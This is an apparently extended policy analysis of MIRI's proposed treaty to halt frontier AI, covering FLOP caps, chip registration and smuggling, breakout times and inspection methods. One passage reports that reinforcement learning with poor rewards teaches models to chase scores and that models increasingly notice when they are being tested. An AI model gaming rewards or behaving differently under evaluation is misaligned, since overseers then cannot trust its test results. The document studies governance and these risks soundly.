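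MIRI's November draft makes approval for a training run much harder to get than its September 2025 draft, published on the *If Anyone Builds It* website. Under the September text, a developer could go ahead if the agency didn't respond within 30 days. The agency could extend that deadline as often as it liked, though states could appeal against excessive delays. Under the November text, inspectors representing the United States and China must be at the site and approve the run in writing before it can start, and either can refuse or demand changes. The whitelist in Article IV is also new. The November body passes information about declared runs to both governments, whereas the September agency would have kept the runs confidential unless it found a violation.

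This makes sense if neither government trusts an international agency to do its checking. But it would take a lot of inspectors, because the smallest supervised run costs $8,400 and universities and start-ups would presumably want to do many of them. Nobody has a good count. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, says the true number of published models could easily be four times its projections at thresholds well below the frontier, such as 10^23 FLOP.

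Inspecting training code would also expose trade secrets. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) illustrates how sensitive this material is. Anthropic let METR, an independent evaluator, see internal evidence, then redacted most of what METR had found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers. MIRI's treaty would show an American company's training code to a Chinese official, and a Chinese company's code to an American one. Inspectors couldn't take data or storage devices out of the building, but they could remember what they read. The whitelist would reduce this problem somewhat, because the code should contain only methods officials already know about, but the training data could still be valuable.

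The technical body can grant exemptions for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other work that its Director-General considers safe. An exemption can allow a supervised run above 10^24 FLOP or create a presumption of approval for runs below that. The September version required a two-thirds vote of a fifteen-member council, while the November version lets the technical body decide, subject to a veto by either Washington or Beijing. A FLOP count doesn't help with these decisions, because a large medical model and a large general one may use the same amount of arithmetic. Officials have to judge what a model is for, and a model trained on enough medical literature may also become good at other things.

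### How tests feed back into the thresholds

Article XIII lets the technical body test any model that a developer has trained or post-trained within the limits. The body's own officials run the tests, at its facilities or at monitored computing sites. Governments may get a summary of the results, but they don't get access to each other's models.

The main purpose of supervision is to find out how capable a given amount of training makes a model. Scher and colleagues expect some progress to continue even with a ban on research, and models from the supervised band would show how much. Officials could also check the training data for dangerous purposes, such as automating AI research. They would have to monitor old models too, because someone might discover a way to prompt them that makes them much more capable without further training.

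If the results are alarming, the Director-General can change the thresholds immediately. The change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it, and either founding member, the United States or China, can veto approval. The September draft would have required only a majority of the council.

The drafters present the veto as protection against pressure to weaken the limits, and it does stop either country from raising the cap alone. But it also lets either country block a cut, which is a weakness because a fixed number of FLOP allows increasingly capable models as methods improve, so an unchanged cap becomes looser in effect.

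People who expect lessons from weak systems to carry over poorly to stronger ones can still consistently base their limits on tests of weak systems. Their doubt is about whether models will stay safe, while Article XIII is mostly about what models can do. But the tests would be more useful if abilities rose smoothly with training. If a dangerous ability appeared suddenly at 10^25 FLOP, tests of models at 10^23 FLOP might not reveal it.

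### Why the drafters chose FLOP and set the cap so low

Scher and colleagues say they would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can know what a model will be able to do before training it. A developer can work out in advance how much computing the training will use, and in recent years developers have made their models more capable largely by using more of it.

The proposal compares its cap to the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. The comparison supports using a number, which leaves less to argue about than a word like "dangerous". But a bomb's yield is fairly close to what the two governments cared about, while FLOP measure only an input to training.

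The drafters set the cap at 10^24 FLOP, below models that already existed, to allow for algorithmic progress. DeepSeek-V3, at 3×10^24 FLOP, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, at about 5×10^24, were both near the state of the art in August 2025. If the training compute needed for a given ability falls threefold each year, as Scher and colleagues assume, the gap between the cap and DeepSeek-V3 allows for only about one year of progress.

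They cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 as a precedent for setting limits below what already exists, since it made the naval powers scrap dozens of large warships. Their own proposal is less strict, because it would ban only new models above the limit and let existing ones stay in use.

The drafters describe the cap as "slightly below" the computing used to train models near the state of the art. This is true of DeepSeek-V3, which used unusually little computing. But the largest known training run, according to Epoch AI, was for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, which used about 5×10^26 FLOP, or 500 times the cap.

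### Frontier models in 2026

Most developers don't publish how much compute they train with, so figures for 2026 are largely guesses. Epoch AI finds that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of Anthropic's Claude Mythos, quotes the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's guess that Mythos took around 10^27 FLOP to train, which would fit that trend.

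In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year had used less than 10^26 FLOP, and many of them considerably less. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on LessWrong, adds that someone at the company confirmed that this includes post-training. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that "most" doesn't rule out the biggest models having used more, and guessed 3×10^26 FLOP for Claude Fable 5.0. So the best models of 2026 probably used between several dozen and a thousand times as much compute as the treaty would allow.

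backslashN considered the disclosure bad news for compute treaties, because it suggests that a secret project could reach the frontier with fewer chips than people had assumed. For MIRI's version, the worry depends on the size of the project. The sixteen H100s that anyone may keep would need 200 years to do 10^26 operations. A hidden cluster of 1,600 could do it in two. Nesov's answer was that everything depends on how much training the more dangerous abilities turn out to need, which is true, and which nobody knows.

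It is harder to say how capable a model trained with less than 10^24 FLOP can now be. In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b, a smaller counterpart to gpt-oss-120b. OpenAI reported that training it took almost ten times fewer chip-hours than training the larger model. If the FLOP fell in proportion, it took about 5×10^23, half the cap. The company said its results on common benchmarks were similar to those of o3-mini, a reasoning model released in January 2025. A developer using the methods of late 2026 could presumably do better. The cap would therefore permit new models that are quite useful, and perhaps more capable than its proposers had in mind.

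### The caps proposed by Miotti and Aguirre

Miotti had already proposed a ban on training above 10^24 FLOP in 2023. Developers training models between a lower threshold of 10^21 FLOP and the ban would have to show that they were following safeguards such as security requirements, risk assessments and outside audits. States would review the ban every year in Geneva. The treaty text acknowledges that both thresholds are imperfect proxies, partly because of algorithmic progress, and lets states add rules based on other criteria, including benchmark scores and dangerous abilities.

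Miotti's cap is the same number as MIRI's, but its counting rule is weaker. Miotti defines FLOP as 32-bit operations, while developers now mostly train with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers. If officials count two 16-bit or four 8-bit operations as one 32-bit operation, developers can run two to four times as many operations as the cap states. If officials read the definition literally, most modern training hardly counts toward the cap.

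*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes a much higher cap of 10^27 FLOP and would also bar any AI system from running at more than 10^20 FLOP/s, about the full rated speed of 100,000 H100s. Developers would have to report their totals once they reached 10^25 FLOP or 10^18 FLOP/s. Aguirre, a physicist at the Future of Life Institute, wants the speed limit because an AI that thinks far faster than people would be hard to supervise however it was trained.

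Aguirre also counts all the computing that could have affected an output, such as training the model, preparing its data, and training any larger model it learned from. This covers distillation, which MIRI's count misses. The count stops where a human has significantly changed the input, and it excludes models that a person tried and discarded.

The total also includes the computing used to produce an answer. A system running at the maximum speed would use 10^27 FLOP in 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days, even if its training had used no computing. Read strictly, the rule would stop an AI from working indefinitely without fresh human input. It would also be very difficult to audit, since auditors would have to trace the source of every piece of training data.

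| | Miotti | Aguirre | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on training above | 10^24 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP (10^23 for post-training) |
| Lighter duties from | 10^21 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP |
| Limit on running speed | none | 10^20 FLOP/s | none |
| Larger model's training counts in distillation | not stated | yes | no |
| Use of existing models above the cap | illegal | illegal | legal |

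The thousandfold gap between Aguirre's cap and MIRI's partly reflects different aims. Aguirre wants the cap to rule out a runaway superintelligence, and concedes that unless it is quite low it probably won't prevent human-level AI that could do serious harm. To address that risk, Aguirre relies on strict legal liability and a licensing system. MIRI's drafters want to halt development before AI can automate AI research, and they rely more on the cap. In March 2025, Aguirre's cap exceeded the computing used in any training run to date. If Greenblatt is right about Mythos, developers had roughly reached the cap about a year later.

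### The dispute over compute as a proxy

Aguirre calls compute a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. The machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker made a general case against relying on compute in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly, and that governments overestimate how well anyone can predict which abilities will appear at which scale. She concluded that the thresholds then used in American and European rules were shortsighted and likely to fail.

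Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended thresholds the same year in *Training Compute Thresholds*, but only as a first filter. Compute correlates with ability, regulators can measure it early, and outsiders can verify it, so it is a good way to pick out the models that deserve a closer look. Heim and Koessler argued that what happens to those models should depend on tests and risk assessments, not on compute alone.

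This supports MIRI's supervised band much better than its ban. Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the count triggers an inspection, as Heim and Koessler recommend. Above 10^24, the count alone is enough to prohibit training, apart from exemptions. MIRI's drafters would answer that a second stage of testing comes too late, because a model has to be built before it can be tested. Hooker's point about prediction helps them. If nobody knows what will appear at 10^26, a compute threshold is a poor tool for a regulator who wants to target real harms, but someone who thinks a single mistake could be fatal has a reason to stay well below that level.

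In November 2026, during a debate between OpenAI and Anthropic about how to pace development, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki suggested that companies set common limits based on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before any post-training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea of shared measures but pointed out that pretraining loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning.

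ITHome's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both have a pretraining loss of about 0.904 and o3 has 0.902, where lower is better. Yet their scores on an index of general ability are 127, 142.5 and 149, respectively. GPT-4.5 has a much better loss, 0.876, but scores only 137. A limit on loss would therefore have caught GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Indexes of this kind use a method from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) that puts models on a single scale even if they were tested on different benchmarks.

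A FLOP cap handles this case slightly better, because MIRI's definition includes reinforcement learning. But it misses improvements that let developers reach the same loss with less computing, which a measure based on loss would capture. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes a METR employee, speaking personally, who thinks loss is a much better guide than compute for this reason. Neither measure shows how capable the finished model will be. Mowshowitz also quotes Yudkowsky as saying of OpenAI's graph that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss.

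Kaplan also warned that a limit on pre-training could push developers to rely more on reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards teach models to chase scores. According to ITHome, Anthropic's automated tests found less misaligned behaviour in its models that had more pre-training. The misalignment score fell from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, the smallest, to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan cautioned that these scores are harder to interpret because models are getting better at noticing tests. MIRI's cap could create a similar incentive, because a company barred from building a bigger model will try to get more out of a small one, and reinforcement learning is an obvious way to do it. The whitelist could restrict this, but only if officials know which uses of reinforcement learning are risky.

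A training cap also doesn't limit the computing used at inference, which gives reasoning models some of their ability. These models work through a problem in writing before they answer, and they often do better when they write for longer. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its capabilities index has risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. The change roughly coincides with the spread of reasoning models and reinforcement learning, though the timing doesn't show how much either contributed.

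The computing available for inference is growing too. Jason Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times while the raw capacity of its chips grew only 2.6 times. Under MIRI's treaty, people could keep running old models for longer, in larger numbers and with better software around them. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that reasoning models may be an early sign of a shift away from large training runs, but they leave inference uncapped to avoid more invasive controls. A government signing in late 2026, a year after they wrote, would freeze training when considerably stronger models were already in use, so Aguirre's idea of a speed limit deserves more attention than MIRI gave it.

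### How far the cap follows from the first-try premise

The cap depends most on step 3 of the argument for a halt, the claim that nobody can tell beforehand which training run will be the dangerous one. The drafters would rather set the cap too low than too high because governments can raise a low cap later but can't undo a disaster (step 1). The cap is enforceable because training requires special hardware (step 6).

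None of this determines the figure of 10^24 FLOP. Suppose someone thinks that the dangerous level, with today's methods, lies between 10^25 and 10^31 FLOP, with each factor of ten equally likely. Aguirre's cap of 10^27 covers two of those six factors of ten, so it leaves a one-in-three chance that some legal run would be dangerous, while a cap of 10^25 leaves none. For someone whose range starts at 10^27, Aguirre's cap is already low enough. Both may believe that failure would be final and that lessons from weak systems carry over poorly, but still disagree about where the range begins, because the premise doesn't settle that.

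Some evidence even supports a higher cap. Developers have trained models with hundreds of times more than 10^24 FLOP, and none of them has been able to defeat humanity, so a new run at 10^25 is unlikely to produce one that can if it uses present methods. The best argument for a lower cap is that methods will improve. If they improve threefold each year, they will make up the factor of 1,000 between the two caps in a little over six years, and a 10^24 run will then be as productive as a 10^27 run is today. The right cap therefore depends on how long the halt has to last and how well governments can suppress research in the meantime. If they could stop algorithmic progress completely, a cap of 10^26 might hold for decades.

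## Moving AI chips into monitored sites and tracking new ones

Governments can enforce a cap on training only if they know where the chips are. Article V of MIRI's November 2025 draft covers existing chips, and Article VI covers chips not yet made.

### What owners would have to do

Any set of AI chips with a combined capacity above 16 H100-equivalents is a covered chip cluster. Chips count as one set if they are in one place, if the links between separate machines carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total, or if they work together on a task. Two standard H100 servers with eight chips each are exactly at the limit, so a company could keep them in its office. A third server in the same building would make all three a covered cluster.

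Each member state would have 120 days to find every covered cluster on its territory and bring it into a site it has declared to the treaty's technical body. Within the same period, the state would have to submit a register of the chips' location, type, number, serial numbers and connections, and then update it at least every 90 days. The sites would have to be easy for inspectors to reach, for example within 12 hours of landing at an international airport. If a state had more sites than inspectors could watch, the technical body could make the state merge some of them.

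A state that wanted to move chips would have to give 14 days' notice and wait for approval. The September draft on the *If Anyone Builds It* website required only that inspectors get a chance to watch. Broken chips would count as working ones until officials certified their destruction, and owners could not destroy chips unsupervised or sell the parts without permission. Otherwise, an owner could report working chips as scrap and use them elsewhere.

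Private owners would still own their chips. A large data centre could stay where it is and keep running old models under monitoring. Owners of clusters smaller than roughly 1,000 chips would have to move their chips to a bigger site and use them remotely. Scher and colleagues don't consider this much of a burden, because many companies already rent chips in distant data centres. They suggest that governments could also buy chips or offer cheap electricity to owners who cooperate. In the United States, the government could use eminent domain to take chips from unwilling owners, with compensation.

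The drafters would accept a less disruptive arrangement if inspectors could monitor chips remotely, but they think reliable on-chip controls are still years away.

### Why the limit is 16 chips

The drafters chose the chip limit to fit the training thresholds. An H100 does 8-bit operations about twice as fast as 16-bit ones, and they assume that a developer gets half of that speed out of it, so the two factors cancel and leave the rated 16-bit speed. Sixteen chips then do

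16 × 990 × 10^12 ≈ 1.58 × 10^16 FLOP per second.

At that speed, 10^22 FLOP takes about 631,000 seconds, which gives the drafters' figures of 7.3 days to enter the supervised band and two years to reach the ban threshold. They consider two years long enough to make reaching that threshold on undeclared chips impractical.

This calculation leaves out the separate limit of 10^23 FLOP for post-training, which the same chips would pass in 73 days. A small company could therefore train an old model with public weights past that limit on hardware it never had to declare. This would still be illegal, and the largest models would be awkward to train on so few chips. But the post-training limit exists to prevent this kind of training, and a 16-chip threshold is too high to prevent it.

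In their book, Yudkowsky and Soares name eight of the most advanced chips of 2024 as a clearly safe limit. Scher (2025) also put the limit at eight H100-equivalents in an August talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* The September draft doubled it to 16, which a note describes as probably still safe for some time. The November drafters kept 16 but accept that eight may turn out to be necessary. They say they chose 16 partly because smaller clusters would be even harder to find.

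Algorithmic progress would weaken any fixed chip limit. If the computing needed for a given ability falls threefold each year, a limit of 16 chips would have to drop to about five after one year, fewer than two after two years, and less than one H100 after three to give the same protection. The chip limit therefore depends heavily on the restrictions on research.

Some of the book's readers objected that the limit would cover consumer graphics cards. MIRI's supporting material had compared the H100 with ordinary computers' main processors, which are far slower at AI work. Graphics cards are a fairer comparison. NVIDIA sells desktop cards for AI that are often within a factor of three of its data-centre chips, though the H100 has more memory than gaming cards. One person who worked on the material expects such cards to count as AI chips.

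Someone with one graphics card wouldn't have a covered cluster. If each card is a third as fast as an H100, it takes 49 of them in one building to exceed the limit, which might affect an animation studio or a university laboratory. Article VI is a bigger problem for gamers because it requires officials to track every new AI chip until it is in a declared cluster. Read literally, that would stop shops from selling the best new cards to the public. The drafters' notes suggest a milder rule, requiring only reasonable efforts to monitor sales of chips above one H100-equivalent, and leave the exact definition of an AI chip to an annex. Exempting everything below one H100-equivalent would protect gamers, but it would also let a patient buyer build a hidden cluster from exempt cards.

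### How governments would find the clusters

The drafters think the difficulty of finding a cluster depends mostly on its size. The training times in the table below use the same assumptions as before, and the power figures are based on 700 watts per chip, without cooling.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | How easy to find | Planned registration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 70 MW | 3 hours | easy | day 1 |
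| 10,000 | 7 MW | 28 hours | probably fairly easy | day 1 |
| 1,000 | 700 kW | 12 days | unclear | day 10 |
| 100 | 70 kW | 117 days | difficult below this size | day 100 |
| 16 | 11 kW | 2 years | difficult | year 2 |

Companies usually announce their biggest data centres, and satellites can detect the substations and waste heat. A cluster of sixteen H100s is harder to detect this way because it draws only about as much power as a home charger for an electric car.

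To find AI chips, Appendix D of the November draft would first require owners to report their clusters. Officials would compare the reports with several years of sales records from chipmakers and server companies. To find large sites, they would also use satellite images and electricity data. They might visit every aluminium smelter and desalination plant, since these use enough power to disguise a data centre. For small clusters, they would depend more on interviews with technicians, tips from whistleblowers, payments for chips that owners hand in, and sting operations in which officials pose as buyers or sellers. Software updates could make some chips report their location, but owners could decline to install them.

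The timetable in the appendix doesn't fit Article V well. Under the timetable, owners must report everything by day 100, but the authorities have two years to track down clusters of between 16 and 100 chips. Article V requires states to locate and consolidate all of these clusters within 120 days. An honest government could therefore miss the legal deadline, and in the meantime other states would have trouble telling it apart from a dishonest one. A hidden cluster of 99 chips could do about 6 × 10^24 FLOP in those two years, or six times the cap. A deadline that varied with cluster size would be more realistic. The drafters consider one but worry it would give states more opportunities to hide chips.

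These methods work less well when the government wants to hide chips, because it controls the police, the sales records and the electricity data that inspectors would use. Scher describes a case in which the United States and China each set some chips aside before the inspectors arrive, then assign a few top scientists to a secret project. A long negotiation would give both governments more time to build hidden sites. The drafters therefore want intelligence agencies to start looking before any agreement takes effect. They also want officials at the largest data centres on the agreement's first day to stop anyone from removing chips.

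### How officials would track new chips

The parts of an AI chip come from different factories. One makes the logic die, which does the arithmetic, and another makes the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that supplies it with data. Other plants package the parts together, test them and build them into servers. Under Article VI, tracking starts when factories make the dies and memory and continues until the chip is installed in a declared cluster. If officials can't monitor a factory, it has to stop making AI chips until they can.

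Sales of chips between member states would normally be approved. Sales of chipmaking machines would need unanimous approval from the Executive Council, because a chip is useful for only a few years but a factory can keep producing new ones. The drafters particularly worry that a country might join, build up its own chip industry and then leave. Officials would by default refuse sales of both chips and machines to non-members. Even ordinary processors would need permission if they are made with 28-nanometre or newer technology. Non-members could still rent monitored chips over the internet, though the drafters would consider banning that too.

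The November draft also lets the Executive Council limit how many AI chips the world makes each year, a power the September version did not include. The limit would allow for replacing old chips and for "modest expansion".

The drafters think this is feasible because so few companies are involved. When they wrote, NVIDIA designed the vast majority of AI chips, TSMC of Taiwan made about 90% of the most advanced logic dies, two or three companies dominated HBM, and only ASML of the Netherlands made the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. Scher guessed that about three factories produced all the logic dies, so inspectors could track everything that left them. Taiwan might not be able to sign the treaty because its status is disputed. The drafters propose that it accept inspections anyway, as it does for its nuclear sites.

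### The chip stock and smuggling in 2026

There are now far more chips to find than when MIRI wrote its draft. By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents, of which roughly 16 million were running, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*. The stock had tripled in a year. Epoch AI also finds that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. If that held through 2026, the total would be around 50 million by year's end.

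Officials could register most of this quickly, because Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate. But a small remainder could still be dangerous. If governments found 99% of 20 million H100-equivalents, they would miss 200,000. Networked together, those chips could perform 10^24 FLOP in an hour and a half and 10^27 in about two months. They would probably belong to many owners, but a state that hid them could gather them. The drafters therefore don't accept tracking only new chips while the old ones become a small share of the total.

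American export controls give some idea of how well tracking works in practice. The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, is about 3% of the world's stock and a third of China's. Prosecutors and journalists had alleged that almost 300,000 were diverted or disappeared. The rest of the estimate is very uncertain because it depends on what share of smuggling has come to light, which Epoch puts at between 10 and 80%.

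Smugglers often used simple methods. Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* reports that the server company Super Micro sold about $2.5 billion of servers to a firm in Bangkok that allegedly shipped them on to China. The smugglers used a hair dryer to peel the labels off real machines and stuck them on dummies to show inspectors. Officials say NVIDIA should have noticed that the firm had too little data-centre space for what it was buying. NVIDIA disputes this. In another case, Taiwanese authorities charged several people with moving 74 servers to China using forklifts and shipping containers. GZERO Media's *How China gets the AI chips it’s not supposed to have* reports that local salespeople often did the inspections, and that prosecutors have accused some inspectors of working with the smugglers.

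Small purchases leave even less evidence. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit trade, found that Chinese universities and institutes had bought at least 56 restricted NVIDIA chips within seven months as part of much larger contracts.

US policy has been inconsistent. Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips* reports that the Trump administration approved shipments of nearly 900,000 advanced chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026. Until late 2026, companies in Singapore could buy advanced chips without a licence. The administration then added licence requirements for five countries, including Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. It also moved to stop Chinese companies from using NVIDIA chips remotely in other countries, according to The Standard's *How the Nvidia scandal exposes Chinese access to US chips*. Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive,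 told the Senate in December 2026 that he believed smuggling was happening.

I would be careful about predicting the treaty's success from this record. Reselling these chips is legal in China today, so American investigators get no help there. Under the treaty, the Chinese government would have promised to find them. Officials would also count chips at their destination, where they could more easily notice a buyer without enough data-centre space. Trade records can also help. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports.

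But smuggling has made the sales records that the drafters want to use less reliable. They may list a chip in Thailand when it is in western China. American officials would have little evidence to check a Chinese declaration against for perhaps a third of China's computing capacity. The dummy servers also suggest that inspectors need to test the machines as well as read their labels.

### Whether the supply chain is still narrow

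Chip design is less concentrated than the drafters describe. In the last quarter of 2025, NVIDIA supplied about 65.5% of the AI computing capacity shipped by the main makers, according to Voronoi's *Ranked*, and Google supplied most of the rest. By the third quarter of 2026, shipments of Google's chips had reached 2 million H100-equivalents, double the previous quarter's total. Having more chip designers makes little difference to inspectors, because Google, AMD and Amazon also rely on TSMC to make their chips.

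China's separate supply chain matters more. Huawei shipped 132,000 H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025, about 3% of the total. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues that Huawei is falling further behind because its manufacturer, SMIC, is limited to older technology. Even on very generous assumptions about the number of chips, it projects that Huawei's output will fall from 5% of NVIDIA's total computing power in 2025 to 2% in 2027. Huawei is more optimistic. City News Service's *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up* (2026) reports that the company has deployed more than 1,000 large systems built from Ascend 910C chips, and that its next chip series should be ready in early 2027, three quarters ahead of schedule.

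A treaty has to deal with the number of chips Huawei makes rather than its market share, which shows how competitive it is. If one quarter's output at the late-2025 rate ran as a single cluster, it could reach 10^27 FLOP in about three months.

Memory is still the weak point in China's supply chain. As of November 2026, no Chinese company was making HBM in volume (Downing, *China's memory giants have a record year*, 2026). CNews' *Китай в полтора раза поднял цены на чипы для ИИ* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that Chinese companies have been getting advanced Korean and American HBM through the grey market. The shortage helped push up the prices of Chinese AI chips by 20 to 50% in two months. Controls on memory could therefore still slow Chinese production considerably. However, Huawei is shipping chips with what it calls its own HBM, and it hasn't disclosed who makes that memory or where,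 which inspectors would need to know from the first day.

Outside China, the supply chain is about as narrow as the drafters assumed. If China cooperated fully, inspectors would have more factories to watch, but still a manageable number. Without its full cooperation, the United States and its allies can no longer count on controlling the world's supply by themselves, and their position will get worse if China learns to make HBM in volume.

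### Breakout time and the case for destroying the chips

Even perfect tracking wouldn't stop a government from openly abandoning the treaty and using its chips to train a superintelligence. Other states would have to dissuade or stop that government within the breakout time, which is the time it would need to finish.

Nobody can calculate the breakout time, because nobody knows how much computing a superintelligence requires. But hardware needn't delay a state much. If 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents made up a third of China's capacity, China had about two million at the end of 2025. If it could connect them all, they would do 10^27 FLOP in six days and 10^28 in two months. The United States has several times as many. A state breaking out would also need time to do research and prepare the training run, especially after years of halted work, but it could do some of that in secret before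 it left the treaty.

To slow withdrawal, Article XV requires a departing state to give 12 months' notice and, during that time, surrender its covered clusters and chip-making machines or make them permanently unusable. A government that intends to race to build frontier AI would probably ignore this. The drafters point out that North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions. They mention stronger options, such as keeping important chips in third countries that could confiscate them, but leave them out of the draft.

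Destroying the chips and dismantling the factories would help much more. Scher and colleagues estimate that a state might then need a decade or longer to rebuild them, and the construction would be hard to hide. Inspections would also be simpler, because any large AI cluster would be a violation, whatever it was running.

Destroying chips without ending production, or ending production without destroying chips, would achieve much less than doing both. If China destroyed its chips but kept its factories, it could complete a 10^27 FLOP run after three months of production at Huawei's late-2025 rate and three months of training, assuming it could still get the memory. If the world kept its chips but stopped making new ones, breakout times would lengthen only as the old chips failed over several years. The drafters mention a production ban as a fallback if tracking proves impossible. Countries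 would still need to search for hidden chips even if they destroyed the declared ones.

Scher and colleagues reject destroying the chips because people would lose AI services they already use. They aren't convinced that a longer breakout time would justify that loss, and they think governments can track chips, check their use and enforce the agreement well enough to stop a rogue state. Keeping the chips also gives countries a reason to join and members something to lose if they leave. They describe the result as a compromise between what would work and what governments might accept, and admit that it may not be the best one.

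Articles V and VI follow from step 4 of the argument for a halt, that one developer is enough to cause the catastrophe, and step 6, that dangerous AI needs a lot of special hardware. Without step 4, governments could register the big data centres and not worry much about the last few per cent of chips.

The first-try premise adds a reason to want the harsher version. If a failure is final and work on weaker systems does little to prevent it, a single successful breakout could mean losing everything, while the benefit of keeping the chips is that people can continue using existing AI. Someone who holds the premise as firmly as Yudkowsky does should value even a one-percentage-point cut in the chance of a breakout more than that benefit.

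The best answer to this is that governments may be more likely to adopt the draft as it stands than a version that destroys the chips. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the draft has a 10% chance of being adopted and the stricter version 5%. Suppose also that a breakout would defeat the draft 5% of the time and the stricter version 1% of the time. The draft then has a 9.5% chance of becoming a treaty that lasts, and the stricter version about 5%. Someone could therefore accept the premise completely and still prefer the milder treaty.

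That answer is weaker once a treaty is in force, because the members could then start reducing their chips in stages. On a strict reading of the premise, they should do so unless it would make important states leave. The draft instead allows the world's stock to grow modestly, which would tend to shorten breakout times. Allowing this growth is easier to defend if the risk of extinction is 10% than if disaster is nearly certain, because at 10% the benefits of the extra chips count for more against a small increase in risk.

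## Checking what the chips are used for

Under MIRI's treaty, a declared data centre may keep running old models but may not train large new ones. Both jobs use the same chips in the same racks, and Article VII covers how to tell them apart. Inspectors get continuous access to every declared cluster, and the treaty's technical body chooses their methods. If those methods can't give the body enough assurance, the operator has to switch the chips off, and someone has to keep confirming that they are off.

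That rule could restrict AI use from the treaty's first day. A year after Scher and Thiergart's 2024 report, Scher and colleagues said verification research was still at an early stage. How much AI people could keep using therefore depends largely on how good the checks are when the treaty starts.

### People, cameras and power meters

The simplest method is to have inspectors on site to count machines, trace cables and confirm that nobody has added anything. Tamper-proof cameras can do part of this work. Both methods are ready now. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already monitors nuclear sites with more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear power plant.

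Watching a site around the clock takes a lot of staff, though. A week has 168 hours, so one post needs more than four people working 40 hours each. One American and one Chinese post at each site would need about nine people, or 4,500 for 500 sites. An inspector who watches only the hardware would notice a new cable but would miss a new program, because nobody can tell what a chip is computing by looking at it.

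Power meters and heat sensors give some clues about what program the chips are running. In a training run, thousands of chips calculate together, pause together to exchange corrections, and repeat this for weeks, while a chatbot's load rises and falls with its users. The meters exist, but an operator can hide the pattern by running filler work that smooths it out. Some permitted jobs, such as translating a large archive, also run at full load all night, so they can look like training. Scher and colleagues expect measurements from outside the building to provide only clues, and think reasonable assurance would require combining methods.

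AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* is more optimistic about human inspectors. It proposes giving American and Chinese officials broad physical access to frontier AI companies and permission to read their internal messages and work logs. On this view, governments don't have to wait for new technology. It would be hard for a company to run a large secret training project if its staff couldn't write to each other about it. But each country would have to let the other's officials read its companies' messages. The approach also works better on companies than on a military unit that is used to keeping secrets.

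Article VII makes concessions to those units. Sensitive sites, such as those of armed forces and intelligence agencies, may get more automated checks and fewer visits from foreigners. Many of these sites have large clusters that do no AI work, and it would be very hard to get governments to sign the treaty without some arrangement of this kind. But they are also where a government would be most likely to hide a forbidden run. The draft addresses this in part by restricting the precision at which chips can calculate. Physical simulations often need high-precision numbers, while developers train AI with low-precision ones, so a chip that handled only high-precision numbers would be poorly suited to training.

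### Slow cables between groups of chips

Inspectors could also make large training runs impractical by connecting chips with slow cables. Scher and colleagues note that, with 2025 algorithms, training sends so much more data between chips than inference does that chips on slow cables can still run models but can't easily train a large one together.

A rough calculation shows the size of the difference. Suppose several groups of chips are training a model with 100 billion weights. At every update, each group has to send a two-byte correction for every weight, or 200 gigabytes. A chatbot's answer of 1,000 tokens takes about four kilobytes, so each group sends as much data per update as 50 million answers. The table shows how long the exchanges alone would take in a run with 100,000 updates. The last column assumes that the groups exchange corrections only once every 100 updates.

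| Speed of the link | One exchange | Exchange at every update | Exchange every 100 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 gigabits per second | 4 seconds | 5 days | 1 hour |
| 25 gigabits per second | 64 seconds | 74 days | 18 hours |
| 1 gigabit per second | 27 minutes | 5 years | 19 days |

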